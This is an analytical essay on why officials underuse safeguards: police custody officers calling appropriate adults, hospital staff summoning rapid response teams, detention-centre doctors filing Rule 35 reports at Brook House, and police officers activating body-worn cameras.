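Some vulnerable people are hard to identify. Bath and colleagues list the obstacles: police had no effective, systematic screening and little training, many conditions have no outward signs, drink and drugs can mask the rest, and some suspects would rather not tell a police officer about their mental health. Research they reviewed suggests that police risk assessments identify between 52 and 63 per cent of people with mental health problems or learning disabilities. If so, officers noticed signs of a problem in many more cases than they recorded as needing an appropriate adult.

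Dehaghani's six months of observation in custody suites help to explain the difference. Some custody officers did not know the definitions in Code C, or had developed their own. They did not treat autistic suspects who seemed intelligent and articulate as vulnerable, although many autistic people have trouble following a line of questioning. Some thought depression was not serious enough to qualify. Others disregarded what suspects told them about their conditions because the suspects "presented well". Officers also left the decision to nurses or doctors, many of whom did not know the criteria. Earlier researchers had found police doctors confusing the need for an appropriate adult with fitness for interview.

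In other cases officers accepted that a suspect was vulnerable but still did not call an appropriate adult. They reasoned that a solicitor was already there, or that the offence was minor and a magistrates' court was unlikely to examine the evidence closely. The liaison and diversion records fit this account. Clients who had an appropriate adult were more likely to be under arrest for violence, sexual offences or arson, and less likely to be under arrest for theft or motoring offences. However, serious offences may also involve more vulnerable people, so the pattern does not prove that officers were reserving appropriate adults for serious cases.

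Officers had practical reasons to limit their use of appropriate adults. Councils have a legal duty to provide appropriate adults for children but not for vulnerable adults, and Cardiff University's *Lack of support for vulnerable adults in police custody* reported that 16 per cent of the population lived in areas with no organised scheme. Without a scheme, an officer whose suspect has no available friend or relative may wait hours for somebody to come, while the time limit on detention runs down. In 2015 Bath and colleagues surveyed custody officers in London, and 36 of the 38 who answered had at some point been unable to find anyone. Most said they would consider releasing the suspect on bail until an appropriate adult was available. One said they would first reassess whether the detainee "still required" one.

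That answer suggests that the difficulty of getting help can change an officer's view of who needs it. The best evidence for this comes from Sussex. Before 2018, people with depression had escaped conviction there because officers had interviewed them without an appropriate adult. The force responded by providing one for every detainee with depression, anxiety or any other vulnerability, and it paid for appropriate adults to be on hand in most of its custody suites. In April 2018 its officers recorded a need in nearly 40 per cent of adult detentions. The force could not sustain the cost, and on 1 November it went back to calling out appropriate adults when required. The recorded rate dropped from around 25 per cent to around 15 per cent in one month.

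The people detained in Sussex probably did not change enough between October and November to explain the drop in the rate. Bath and Dehaghani think the earlier rate may be close to the true level of need, since it matches the clinical estimates and officers at the time had good reason to record what they saw. But it could also have been too high. An officer with an appropriate adult nearby loses nothing by asking her to help with a doubtful case, and the force recalled that its rate had at one stage reached 50 or 60 per cent. In November, officers may therefore have both missed more vulnerable suspects and made fewer unnecessary calls.

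Whether officers record a need depends on more than whether they can recognise one. Once they expect a slow response to a call, they may stop looking for reasons to make one, and the records will then show a suspect with no vulnerability instead of a vulnerable suspect for whom nobody called. Training officers to spot learning disabilities would help with only part of this problem. Northern Ireland, which has a single publicly funded service with paid staff, recorded a need in 10.6 per cent of adult detentions in 2018/19. It also has more mental ill health than England, so its better provision explains at most part of the difference between the two.

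### Rewording the criteria

In July 2018 the Home Office rewrote the criteria for calling an appropriate adult. Until then, officers had to call one if they had any suspicion that a suspect might have a mental disorder or be otherwise mentally vulnerable. Under the new criteria, they had to consider what the person might find difficult, such as understanding questions or the consequences of an answer. A diagnosis was no longer sufficient, and it was not required. Officers also had to actively look for signs of vulnerability and record them.

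Bath and Dehaghani asked for monthly figures to look for an effect. In the 29 forces with complete data, the average recorded rate was 6.6 per cent in the four months before the change and 6.1 per cent in the eight months after it, while the rate in the median force rose from 5.2 to 5.8 per cent. Sussex probably accounts for much of the fall in the average, since it had at least 2.5 per cent of the detentions and its rate fell by about 26 percentage points over the year. They found no statistically significant difference in the average, and Northern Ireland's rate changed more over the year although its rules stayed the same. Bath said in The Justice Gap's *Appropriate adults* that the changes had made "no significant difference at all".

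Eight months of incomplete data could hide a modest effect. The revision also gave officers grounds to call less often by removing the automatic link to a diagnosis, but the duty to look for signs should have led them to call more. These effects may have roughly cancelled out, which would explain the flat total.

Officers may also never have worked from the text that changed. Sussex gave its custody officers a flowchart whose first question was whether the suspect had a clinically recognised condition. If the answer was no, the suspect would not get an appropriate adult. This is contrary to Code C, under which a reason to suspect difficulty is enough, with or without a diagnosis. The recorded rate in Sussex had also begun to fall before the new rules took effect. A member of the force recalled that custody officers knew what was coming and "took their foot off the pedal a bit", without any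 instruction from their commanders.

The new wording also did not address the wait for an appropriate adult to arrive. In the same month, the Home Office published a partnership agreement to encourage local provision of appropriate adults for vulnerable adult suspects, but it was voluntary, and councils still had no duty to provide them.

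## Deciding whether to call: deteriorating patients in hospital

Hospital staff have an easier task than custody officers, who have to infer vulnerability from how a suspect talks and behaves. Most of the criteria for calling an emergency team are numbers on a patient's chart. Staff sometimes overlook these numbers, and sometimes they know that a patient meets the criteria but still do not call.

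### How a rapid response system works

A rapid response system brings intensive care staff to a patient who is becoming dangerously ill on an ordinary ward. Liverpool Hospital in Sydney set up the first such team around 1990, and hospitals in many countries now have a "medical emergency team" or "rapid response team". Traditionally, a worried nurse would call one of the patient's own doctors, and a cardiac arrest team would come only once the heart had stopped. Many patients who have a cardiac arrest show warning signs in the six to eight hours before it, according to *Rapid response* (2009), a case report from Denver Health Medical Center. An emergency team can treat them during those hours.

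The criteria for calling differ slightly between hospitals. *Six year audit of cardiac arrests and medical emergency team calls* (Buist, Harrison and colleagues, 2007) lists those at Dandenong Hospital near Melbourne. Staff there can call if a patient takes more than 30 or fewer than 6 breaths a minute, has a pulse above 130, has blood pressure below 90 despite treatment, or becomes less conscious. They can also call simply because they are concerned. An intensive care nurse and two doctors then come to the bedside. In England, patients and families can ask for an urgent review themselves under Martha's Rule.

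The "afferent limb" of the system is the first half, in which ward staff identify the patient and call the team. The "efferent limb" is the team's response. The names come from the nerves that carry signals to and from the brain. Clinicians therefore describe a missed or late call as "afferent limb failure". *Diurnal variation in the performance of rapid response systems*, a review article, divides it into failures of detection, recording and action.

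Hospital staff often don't know that a patient's vital signs are abnormal. *Afferent limb failure revisited*, by Tirkkonen, Skrifvars and colleagues, cites a Danish study of 155 ward patients with at least one abnormal vital sign. Staff knew of none of the abnormalities in 67 patients, only some of them in another 20, and all of them in the remaining 68 (44 per cent).

Staff can act on a change in vital signs only if someone has measured it. *National Survey* received 62 responses about care in Spanish hospitals. Of these, 27 reported that staff measured vital signs only once a shift, and half reported that staff did not routinely measure breathing rate. None reported an automated alarm that went straight to the emergency team, so a member of staff had to make the call.

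### The MERIT trial

*Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (MERIT study investigators, 2005) reports a trial of emergency teams in 23 Australian hospitals. The investigators randomly assigned 12 hospitals to introduce a team and 11 to carry on as before. This cluster-randomised design suits a service that every ward in a hospital shares.

Chrysochoou and Gunn (2006) describe the trial's stages in *Demonstrating the benefit of medical emergency teams (MET) proves more difficult*. The investigators collected two months of baseline data, and the 12 hospitals then spent four months preparing their staff with lectures, videotapes and booklets. Posters displayed the calling criteria, and staff had a copy attached to their identity badges. The investigators then compared outcomes over six months. Their main measure combined cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions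 to intensive care.

| Per 1,000 admissions | Hospitals without a new team | Hospitals with a new team |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency calls | 3.1 | 8.7 |
| Any of the three outcomes | 5.86 | 5.31 |
| Cardiac arrests | 1.64 | 1.31 |
| Unplanned intensive care admissions | 4.68 | 4.19 |
| Unexpected deaths | 1.18 | 1.06 |

Calls nearly tripled, but no difference in outcomes was statistically significant. The combined rate was 9 per cent lower in hospitals with a team, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64).

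The trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit. The investigators had calculated that 18 hospitals would be enough to detect a 30 per cent reduction. But the outcomes were rarer and varied more between hospitals than they expected, and they later estimated that they would have needed more than 100 hospitals.

Staff also did not call the team for many of the patients it could have helped. Secondary accounts give two figures for how often they called, and the figures cover different patients:

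- The 30 per cent figure, from the investigators' own summary, covers patients who met the criteria and were later admitted to intensive care.
- The 41 per cent figure, which *Rapid response* cites, covers patients who met the criteria and later had any of the trial's adverse events. It may be higher because it includes cardiac arrests, when staff are especially likely to call.

Both figures leave out patients who met the criteria and recovered, so neither is a use rate for everyone who met them. Chrysochoou and Gunn obscure this by writing that staff called in only 30 per cent of cases that met the criteria. Accounts of the cardiac arrests are also hard to reconcile. Buist and colleagues took the trial's figures to mean that staff had failed to call before 30 per cent of arrests that followed at least 15 minutes of warning signs. AHRQ PSNet's *The relationship between early emergency team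 calls and serious adverse events* (2010) describes a failure to call for most patients who later had an arrest. Both accounts could be right if many of those patients had no recorded warning signs.

Missed calls make a trial like this hard to interpret. Suppose a visit from the team halves a patient's risk of a bad outcome, but staff call for only 40 per cent of eligible patients. Bad outcomes among eligible patients would then fall by 20 per cent (0.4 × 0.5), less than the trial set out to detect. A null result could therefore mean either that the team's visits don't help or that staff seldom call the team.

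The extra calls may also have been for the wrong patients. According to The Hospitalist's *The Questionable Benefit of Medical Emergency Teams*, staff in both groups of hospitals called at similar rates for patients with recorded warning signs before a cardiac arrest or unexpected death. In hospitals with a new team, more than 80 per cent of calls were not linked to an arrest or death, compared with half in the others. This count does not separate any calls that prevented an arrest from any that were unnecessary.

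Ranji, Auerbach and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of Rapid Response Systems on Clinical Outcomes*, give reasons to doubt the earlier, more favourable studies. They pooled studies that compared the same hospital before and after it introduced a rapid response team, and found that deaths fell by 18 per cent and cardiac arrests by 27 per cent. But in a similar before-and-after comparison, deaths fell by 27 per cent and arrests by 37 per cent in the MERIT hospitals that introduced no team, so hospitals may have been improving for other reasons. Some of the earlier studies also counted every call to the cardiac arrest team as an arrest, and those calls would probably fall once staff had another team to call.

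### Why later audits give different rates

Since MERIT, researchers have mostly measured missed calls by starting from an event and checking the patient's earlier records. *Documenting Rapid Response System afferent limb failure and associated patient outcomes* (Trinkle and Flabouris, 2011) examined 575 events in 443 patients over six months: 395 emergency team calls, 145 unplanned intensive care admissions and 35 cardiac arrests. In 131 of the events (22.8 per cent), the records showed that the patient had met the criteria for a call during the previous 24 hours and nobody had called.

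Tirkkonen and colleagues studied 5,568 patients for whom staff called an emergency team in 2017 or 2018, at two Finnish hospitals and one Australian hospital. For 927 of them (17 per cent), staff recorded signs that met the criteria for calling between 20 minutes and four hours before they called. Barbosa, Gomes and colleagues (2016), in *Failure to activate the in-hospital emergency team*, found missed or late calls in 22.1 per cent of 285 activations at a Portuguese hospital. They excluded another 193 activations because the records were incomplete or the patient had been in hospital for less than six hours.

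The drop from 70 per cent of cases missed in MERIT to about 20 per cent does not show that staff improved, because the same ward could produce both figures. Suppose that 100 patients on a ward meet the criteria, and staff call promptly for 40, late for 10 and never for 50. Three of the first group, three of the second and four of the third go to intensive care, and the other 46 patients for whom nobody called recover on the ward. Of the ten patients who went to intensive care, seven (70 per cent) had no prompt call, but of the 50 calls that staff made, ten (20 per cent) were late.

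| Method | Patients or events counted | Published share missed or late | Share on the invented ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The MERIT investigators | Patients who met the criteria and went to intensive care | 70% | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Trinkle and Flabouris | Emergency calls, cardiac arrests and unplanned intensive care admissions | 22.8% | 14 of 54 (26%) |
| Tirkkonen and colleagues | Patients who eventually received a call | 17% | 10 of 50 (20%) |
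| Review of every patient's chart | All patients who met the criteria | – | 60 of 100 (60%) |

Staff behave the same way in every row. A study that counts only patients who received a call misses every patient who never received one. Trinkle and Flabouris could find only those who later had an arrest or went to intensive care. They also looked back 24 hours instead of four, so they covered a longer period in which a call could have been missed.

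Two studies used methods that can find patients who recovered without a call. Guinane, Bucknall and colleagues (2013) reviewed the charts of everyone who left a private Melbourne hospital during one week and had spent at least 24 hours on a general ward. In *Responding to medical emergencies*, Bucknall, Jones and colleagues (2013) surveyed inpatients in ten hospitals and checked each patient's vital signs. When a patient met the criteria for a call, the researchers told the ward manager, which could prompt a call that staff would not otherwise have made.

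Tirkkonen and colleagues left out nurse worry as a criterion because even a complete chart review cannot reliably identify patients who qualified only for that reason.

### When a call is worth making

A simple formula gives the point at which a call becomes worthwhile. Let *p* be the probability that the patient really needs help, C_f the cost of a false alarm and C_m the cost of a miss. A call has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_f, because it is wasted if the patient did not need it. Staying silent has an expected cost of *p* × C_m. Calling is therefore the better choice when:

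**p > C_f ÷ (C_f + C_m)**

The threshold for calling depends on how many times worse a miss is than an unnecessary visit. If a miss is 99 times as harmful to the patient, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 99), or 1 per cent, so staff should call even if the patient will almost certainly be fine.

The nurse faces different consequences, such as a doctor's sharp remark after a false alarm or an investigation after a miss. If these harms to her are scored as 1 and 4, her threshold for calling is 1 ÷ 5, or 20 per cent. When the probability that the patient needs help is between 1 and 20 per cent, the patient would want her to call, but she would be better off not calling. Most nurses care about more than the consequences for themselves, so their real thresholds probably lie between the two.

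Many ward patients who meet the criteria may fall in that range. *Rapid response* combines the rate of adverse events in MERIT, 0.6 per cent of patients, with another study's estimate of how well the criteria predict them. Among 10,000 patients, 60 would have a cardiac arrest, die or need intensive care, and the criteria would identify 42 of them (70 per cent). The criteria would also flag about 1,392 of the other 9,940 patients (14 per cent). Of the 1,434 patients flagged, only about 3 per cent would have an adverse event.

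A 3 per cent risk clearly justifies a call by the patient's threshold but clearly not by the nurse's. The case report suggests that nurses may call so seldom partly because they try to avoid false alarms. It also concludes that 33 calls would prevent one event, which assumes that the team succeeds every time. However, the 3 per cent figure probably understates how many patients need a visit, because some who avoid all three outcomes would still benefit from earlier treatment.

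Such a low rate also makes experience misleading. If 3 per cent of patients who meet the criteria have an event, a nurse who sees 20 of them has a 54 per cent chance of seeing no events (0.97 to the power of 20). She could conclude that the criteria are useless. This is one way a conscientious nurse can develop alarm fatigue, which is declining attention to warnings after many that needed no action. She may underestimate the probability that a patient needs help, or stop noticing that a pulse of 135 is a criterion. Reassuring her that nobody will criticise an unnecessary call would not correct either problem.

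Applying the same criteria to patients at higher risk would help. If their risk of an event were 3 per cent instead of 0.6 per cent, about 13 per cent of those who met the criteria would have an event.

### Why staff who recognise the signs stay silent

In 2001 a previously healthy 47-year-old man died at Dandenong Hospital after chest surgery. His pulse had been fast and his blood pressure low for 14 hours. Nurses recorded the abnormal signs and contacted a junior doctor, who came promptly, began treatment and consulted a more senior doctor, the registrar. Nobody called the emergency team, and a coroner found that the failure to call contributed to his death.

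Buist and colleagues, who worked at the hospital, found that staff had known the patient met the criteria for an emergency call. The nurses were reluctant to go outside the usual hierarchy, and the doctor's prompt visit reassured them. Four junior doctors looked after the man in turn, and all were worried, but each passed the problem to the next shift or up to the registrar. Everyone said he looked "too well" for an emergency call.

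The threshold model sorts these reasons by what they change. Because the man looked healthy, staff thought he was less likely to need help. Interview studies that Tirkkonen and colleagues review found the same effect elsewhere. When a patient looked well, ward staff doubted their own measurements and waited for more signs to become abnormal. At the Austin Hospital in Melbourne, 62 per cent of nurses said they would call the team for a patient who met the criteria but did not look unwell.

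Fear of criticism makes a false alarm worse for the person who raises it. In the interview studies, staff feared that others would criticise them for calling unnecessarily, and some felt anxious about the emergency team. If this fear doubles the weight a nurse gives a false alarm from 1 to 2, her threshold for calling rises from 20 to 33 per cent.

Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard Business School, defines "psychological safety" as a team's shared belief that its members can speak up, ask for help or admit a mistake without being humiliated or punished. In the model, greater psychological safety lowers C_f, but it may do little to help a nurse who has never learned the criteria for calling.

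Hierarchy can discourage nurses from calling the emergency team even when nobody is unkind. A friendlier team would not solve this problem, because calling it may seem like telling the patient's own doctors that their care is inadequate. Nurses at the Austin Hospital valued the team, but their survey answers suggested that they held back more out of loyalty to the practice of calling the patient's own doctors first than out of fear of criticism.

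The four doctors at Dandenong also show how responsibility can diffuse across a group. Each could expect another to act, which made staying silent seem less dangerous. If a nurse thinks there is an even chance that a colleague will call anyway, the expected harm from her own silence falls from 4 to 2, and her threshold for calling again rises to 33 per cent. Adding the fear of criticism raises it to 50 per cent. But if everyone on the ward reasons this way, the colleague may never call.

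Workload is harder to classify. A nurse who stays with the emergency team has less time for her other patients, so a false alarm can harm them as well as inconvenience her. That harm belongs in the patients' threshold too. The studies of missed calls provide little direct evidence of how much workload matters. Tirkkonen and colleagues, for example, could not account for staffing levels.

More recently, Sprogis (2023), in *Exploring the pre-medical emergency team tier of rapid response systems*, studied reviews that come before an emergency team call, when a patient's condition is worsening but less severe. Calling for such a review should be easier, since it typically brings a ward doctor instead of an intensive care team. Sprogis still found gaps between policy and practice, which she attributed partly to staff using discretion and partly to barriers in the system.

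Nurse surveys from MERIT give some support to both knowledge and culture as explanations. Cretikos, Chen and colleagues (2007), in *The effectiveness of implementation of the medical emergency team (MET) system*, surveyed ward nurses in the 12 hospitals that introduced teams. Hospitals used the team more when their nurses knew the calling criteria, understood the team's purpose and viewed it positively. However, the study measured use as the share of calls unconnected with an arrest or death, not the share of eligible patients for whom staff called the team. Nurses may also have liked the team because they had already seen it work.

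Dandenong tried to change several of these things at once. New doctors heard a lecture about the man's death, and registrars practised emergencies in a simulator with nurses. Intensive care liaison nurses visited the wards and could refer a patient when staff were unsure whether to call. Ward staff also received feedback about calls they had failed to make, which should make missing a call feel worse and so lower their threshold for calling.

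Between 2000 and 2005, emergency team calls at Dandenong Hospital rose by 46 per cent, and cardiac arrests fell from 2.4 to 0.66 per 1,000 admissions. Buist and colleagues acknowledge that the fall may have had other causes, since doctors were learning to write more appropriate "not for resuscitation" orders and admissions were rising. They also had no comparable data from neighbouring hospitals.

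Denver Health made the call compulsory and sent it to the patient's own doctors, who had to examine the patient at once. A nurse who called was therefore following a rule and did not have to bypass those doctors, but staff still did not always comply. Cardiac arrests fell from 4.1 to 2.3 a month, although this too was a before-and-after comparison without a control group.

### Whether silence can be good judgement

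Staff who do not call may be right, and a low use rate may partly reflect their skill. If only about 3 per cent of patients who meet the criteria have a serious event, most would have been fine without a visit. An experienced nurse can also notice things the criteria do not cover, for example that a patient's pulse is fast because he has just walked back from the bathroom. Calling for every qualifying patient would take the emergency team away from people who need it more.

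A case in Denver shows how hard it is to tell whether staff who don't activate the compulsory procedure are skilful or lucky. At 21:32 on her seventh day in hospital, a 59-year-old woman had a pulse of 149 and needed extra oxygen for the first time. Staff called the covering doctors but did not activate the procedure, and nobody examined her at the bedside. Her chest X-ray was normal, and her vital signs were normal by 23:45, although she still needed the oxygen. The decision not to activate the procedure then looked sensible. Just before noon the next day, her blood pressure fell to 60/40, and a scan showed a large blood clot almost blocking an artery to her lungs. This time staff activated the procedure, doctors arrived within two minutes, and she survived. The authors think a bedside examination the night before might have found the clot while she was still stable.

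Tirkkonen and colleagues argue that fears of false alarms are largely unfounded, because 63 per cent of all patients, and 82 per cent of those with a late call, still had abnormal vital signs when the team arrived. This shows that the measurements were usually real and the problem had usually lasted. But it doesn't show that those patients needed the team, since most of them qualified for a call by having an abnormal sign.

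The patients' later outcomes are better evidence. Of those who had abnormal signs when the team arrived, 16 per cent died in hospital, compared with 8 per cent of the others. Even when the signs were back to normal, one patient in eight died or went to intensive care. Many of those calls would have looked like false alarms at the time. A risk of one in eight is below the nurse's 20 per cent threshold but far above the patient's 1 per cent. However, these patients may have been sicker than the average patient who meets the criteria, because staff had chosen to call for them.

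Patients whose calls were late also did worse. Nineteen per cent died in hospital and 32 per cent went to intensive care, compared with 12 per cent for each outcome among patients without a recorded delay. Part of this gap is probably due to differences in how ill the patients were before the delay. When the team arrived, 18 per cent of patients with a delay had normal vital signs, compared with about 40 per cent of those without one, so the delayed patients were sicker by then. The delay may have made them sicker, or they may have been more seriously ill from the start.

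Tirkkonen and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, type of admission and several other factors. They could not adjust for diagnosis, the number of other illnesses or staffing. They also adjusted for whether the patient went to intensive care and whether the team placed new limits on treatment. Both happen after the call, so a delay in calling could influence them, and adjusting for them could hide some of the harm the delay does.

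Trinkle and Flabouris found that patients with a missed call died in hospital about as often as those without (39 per cent against 37), but were more likely to have an unplanned intensive care admission (34 per cent against 23). Deaths were also more common when staff had recorded qualifying signs in several time periods than in only one (53 per cent against 32). This could be because long delays are harmful and brief ones often are not, or because the sickest patients' signs stay abnormal for longer.

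Neither study can show how often staff are right not to call, because both leave out patients who met the criteria, received no call and recovered. Those are the patients for whom that decision may have been right. A fair test would randomly assign some patients to an immediate visit and compare them with others who had the same abnormal signs. MERIT came closest, but it randomised hospitals rather than individual patients, and staff still decided which patients the team saw.

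The evidence against waiting is strongest for breathing problems. When staff called late for patients with abnormal breathing or low oxygen, the patients' odds of dying in hospital were 71 per cent higher after adjustment (95 per cent confidence interval 29 to 127 per cent). Tirkkonen and colleagues found no significant link with deaths when the delay involved only pulse and blood pressure, or only consciousness and seizures. Patients whose only abnormal sign when the team arrived was pulse or blood pressure were more likely to survive than those with no abnormal signs. A nurse who waits a few minutes to recheck a fast pulse may therefore be using good judgement, but the case for waiting is much weaker when the patient is struggling to breathe. Staff could easily miss an abnormal breathing rate on the Spanish wards that did not routinely measure it.

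## When staff have reasons not to act: immigration detention and police cameras

A hospital that sets up an emergency team wants its nurses to call the team. Some safeguards, however, work against what the organisation is trying to do, or create evidence about the person who activates them. A doctor in an immigration removal centre can make the government reconsider detaining a patient it wants to remove from the country. A police officer who switches on a body-worn camera records his own conduct as well as the suspect's. In the threshold model of hospital calls, either problem would raise the level of evidence that staff want before they act. Prison officials who decide whether to seek a dying prisoner's early release have a similar conflict.

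Doctors and police officers sometimes fail to act because they forget, follow their colleagues' habits or misunderstand the rules. This can leave the same gap in the records as a deliberate failure to act, so a conflict of interest does not prove that anyone acted on it.

### How a doctor's report leads to a review

The Home Office uses immigration removal centres to hold people whom it may remove from the UK. Under Rule 35 of the Detention Centre Rules 2001, a doctor at the centre must report a detainee to the centre manager in any of three situations, listed in the Brook House Inquiry's *Reports by a medical practitioner*:

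- Rule 35(1): continued detention is likely to harm the person's health.
- Rule 35(2): the doctor suspects that the person has suicidal intentions.
- Rule 35(3): the doctor is concerned that the person may have been a victim of torture.

The manager must tell the Home Office "without delay", and the Home Office must then review the person's detention and consider release. Its policy presumes against detaining vulnerable adults, but officials can still keep them in detention if other considerations, such as a criminal record or a risk of absconding, outweigh that presumption. From 2019 to mid-2022, between 31 and 55 per cent of reports each quarter ended in release.

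Officials give limited weight to a detainee's own account, more to a professional's opinion that the person is at risk, and most to a professional's opinion that detention is likely to cause harm. A doctor who describes a patient's scars in the report without addressing the likely effect of detention therefore triggers the review but weakens the case for release.

Under a related rule, every new arrival should see a doctor within 24 hours. According to the Brook House Inquiry's *Safeguards for vulnerable individuals*, these appointments lasted five minutes, and some people saw only a nurse. Staff did not write Rule 35 reports at this first examination but booked a second appointment, so a vulnerable person could stay in detention longer before anyone told the Home Office about them.

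### Brook House in 2017

The Inquiry examined how people detained at Brook House, a centre beside Gatwick Airport, were mistreated between April and August 2017. The BBC's *Panorama* had broadcast footage of the abuse. Doctors at the centre wrote eight Rule 35(1) reports in all of 2017. They wrote no Rule 35(2) reports that year or in the next four years.

During the five months that the Brook House Inquiry examined, staff opened 195 new care plans for people they thought might harm or kill themselves. The centre held an average of 456 people a month. Any member of staff can open one of these plans, known as ACDT (Assessment Care in Detention and Teamwork). The plan sets how closely staff must watch the person, up to constant observation, but it doesn't provide treatment or require anyone to review the person's detention.

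Some of the 195 plans probably concerned people who did not qualify for a suicide report. Dr Sarah Bromley, medical director of PPG, which later provided health care at the centre, told the Inquiry that self-harm does not always indicate suicidal thoughts. But zero reports would be the right number only if no doctor had reason to suspect suicidal intentions in anybody at Brook House for five years, and the case of one man, whom the Inquiry calls D1914, rules that out.

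### Nine forms and one report

D1914 had a double heart bypass before he came to Brook House, and he went to hospital four times during his four months at the centre. The Inquiry concluded that his medical history justified a Rule 35(1) report when he arrived.

| Date in 2017 | What happened | Report that was due |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | He suggested he would die if returned to Romania, and staff opened a care plan | 35(1) |
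| 27 May | Staff used force on him so that the Home Office could remove him from the UK | 35(1) |
| 5 July | He cut his arms and neck and took an overdose, and staff opened a second plan | 35(1) and 35(2) |
| 13 July | A doctor recorded concern that his condition was deteriorating | 35(1) |
| 17 July | Another doctor wrote a Rule 35(1) report | – |
| August | The Home Office released him | – |

In the meantime, staff had sent the Home Office nine "Part C" forms about him between 11 April and 13 July, including one on the day of his suicide attempt and one on each of the next two days. Part C is part of a form mainly about the risk a detainee poses to others, and staff might properly use it to report a fight. The Home Office does not have to review anyone's detention when it receives one, and none of the nine led to a review.

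Twelve days after the detainee tried to kill himself, the doctor wrote in the single Rule 35 report that he had "no mental health issues". The report was wrong, but it still led to his release within weeks because it obliged officials to look at his case, whatever its findings on his mental health.

The staff had therefore recognised that he was at risk and reported it, but through a procedure that could not do what Rule 35 does. Using a substitute like this can be worse than doing nothing, because whoever fills in the form may feel they have dealt with the problem, and anyone who later reads the file will see that someone raised it. Similarly, the junior doctors at Dandenong Hospital told the registrar about their patient instead of calling the emergency team.

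Another man's case was similar to D1914's. In March 2017, staff sent four Part C forms about his mental health and his self-harm or suicide attempts, but the Home Office did not review his detention. It decided to release him after his lawyers wrote to it. A doctor completed a Rule 35(1) report on the day the man left.

### Why nobody corrected the practice

Neither the Home Office nor G4S Health Services, which then provided health care at Brook House, checked the quality of Rule 35 reports. A Home Office team sent reports back if they were too incomplete for a decision, but doctors received no other systematic feedback. Dr James Hard, the Inquiry's medical expert, judged about 75 per cent of the torture reports he reviewed inadequate. Many gave no conclusion about whether torture might have happened, or none about the effect of detention.

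A senior Home Office official told the Brook House Inquiry that he had not known that Part C forms were being used in place of Rule 35 reports. But the Inquiry's *Further changes required* describes evidence from Sandra Calver, the centre's head of health care, that the Home Office knew about the low number of reports and the large number of care plans. The Home Office never raised a concern about the missing reports with her or with Dr Husein Oozeerally, one of the centre's doctors.

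Oozeerally explained the practice by saying that Part C forms were "more dynamic" and got a faster response, and that they led the Home Office to review cases and release people. The Brook House Inquiry rejected this because he offered no evidence and identified no one a form had helped.

His other reason was that health care staff could manage patients' conditions inside the centre, so those patients did not meet the threshold for a Rule 35 report. Older Home Office guidance had used a similar test of "satisfactory management". In 2016 Stephen Shaw, a former prisons ombudsman, recommended abolishing it because it had no clear clinical meaning. It also encouraged staff to wait until a patient had deteriorated. The test in Rule 35(1) is whether detention is likely to harm someone, and a patient may be getting worse even if a nurse can control their symptoms today.

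Bromley argued that if doctors applied the rules literally, almost everyone in detention might need a report, and the most vulnerable people would be hard to identify. The Inquiry called this explanation "deficient". Her concern is reasonable for Rule 35(1), since detention could damage almost anyone's mental health, but the rule covers only people it is *likely* to harm.

The argument is weaker for suicide reports. In the six months before a 2022 inspection, 60 people at Brook House were under constant watch over self-harm concerns, and doctors wrote one report that mentioned suicidal thoughts. By the time of the Inquiry's hearings, the centre offered 17 Rule 35 appointments a week, or about 440 in six months. At that rate, seeing all 60 people would have taken about one appointment in seven. That would have lengthened an existing backlog, but it would not have made urgent cases much harder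 to pick out.

### What inspectors found in 2025

In a letter in April 2022, the Home Office and NHS England told staff to stop using Part C forms in place of Rule 35 reports. The Inquiry received a copy one working day before a Home Office official was due to give evidence. It later recommended mandatory annual training and regular audits of how doctors use the rule.

Inspectors returned to Brook House in July 2025. By then medical staff had received training, but HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *Report on an independent review of progress at Brook House* still describes an "almost routine failure" to report people whom staff suspected of being suicidal. One detainee told health care staff that he would kill himself, and his cellmate described twice stopping him from trying to hang himself. Staff watched the detainee constantly for 66 hours, but no doctor wrote a report.

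EIN, an immigration law information service, gives similar counts for two other centres.

| Centre | Constant watches in six months | Suicide reports | Reports as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brook House, 2022 | 60 people | 1 | 2% |
| Brook House, 2025 | 28 people | 3 | 11% |
| Dungavel | 36 | 3 | 8% |
| Colnbrook | 37 | 5 | 14% |

These shares only approximate how often doctors used the safeguard. A few people on constant watch may not have been suicidal, and some reports may concern people whom staff never put on watch. But even if only half of those on watch were suicidal, doctors at all three centres would have failed to report most of that half.

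Doctors at Brook House wrote ten Rule 35(1) reports in six months, compared with eight in all of 2017. HM Inspectorate of Prisons thought most of the reports it saw were good, but still found the number too low. Doctors had written no report on an increasingly psychotic man, even after a psychiatrist recommended detaining him under the Mental Health Act.

Medical Justice, a charity that arranges independent medical assessments for detainees, found that only 6 per cent of clients whom its clinicians judged to have been harmed by detention had a Rule 35(1) report. People who reach the charity may be more unwell than other detainees, or more likely to have been missed, so the figure cannot be applied to everyone in detention. The Home Office's national statistics do not give a rate of use either, because they count only the reports that doctors wrote. Chambers (2026) criticises the department's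 data collection in *The Home Office's troubling approach to data collection on safeguarding people*.

Rule 35 reports had also become less likely to lead to release. In the six months before the 2025 visit, the Home Office released 16 per cent of people at Brook House who had one, half the share at the inspection a year earlier. In two cases, officials failed to place detainees at the highest level of risk despite a doctor's clear finding that their mental health would probably deteriorate in detention. Delays in finding accommodation also kept some people in detention after they were granted bail. Doctors may feel less reason to write reports when they see that few lead to release.

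### Cameras that officers switch on

Police officers' use of body-worn cameras is easier to measure, because departments log incidents separately from recordings. Officers have to press a button to start recording, because the cameras do not record all the time, partly due to the cost of storing footage and partly because officers need some privacy during a shift.

When Phoenix, Arizona, first tried the cameras, officers recorded fewer than 30 per cent of the incidents they should have, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Phoenix Site Spotlight*. In *The Achilles heel of Police Body-Worn Cameras*, Katz and Huff (2022) examined 146,601 later incidents there, from May 2017 to November 2018. The original policy required officers to start recording when they made contact with a member of the public, and they did so in 40 per cent of incidents. After the department required them to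 start when they set out for a call, the share rose to 73 per cent.

The study's press release, *Departmental policies key to police officers' decisions to activate body-worn cameras* (2022), reports much larger increases in activation, of 315 per cent after the department announced the change and 295 per cent after it took effect. An increase of 315 per cent on a base of 40 per cent would mean officers recorded 166 per cent of incidents, which is impossible.

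The release almost certainly describes a change in the *odds*, the number of recorded incidents for each unrecorded one. When the share of incidents that officers recorded rose from 40 to 73 per cent, the odds rose from 0.67 to 2.70, an increase of about 306 per cent. The share itself rose by 33 percentage points, a relative increase of a little over 80 per cent.

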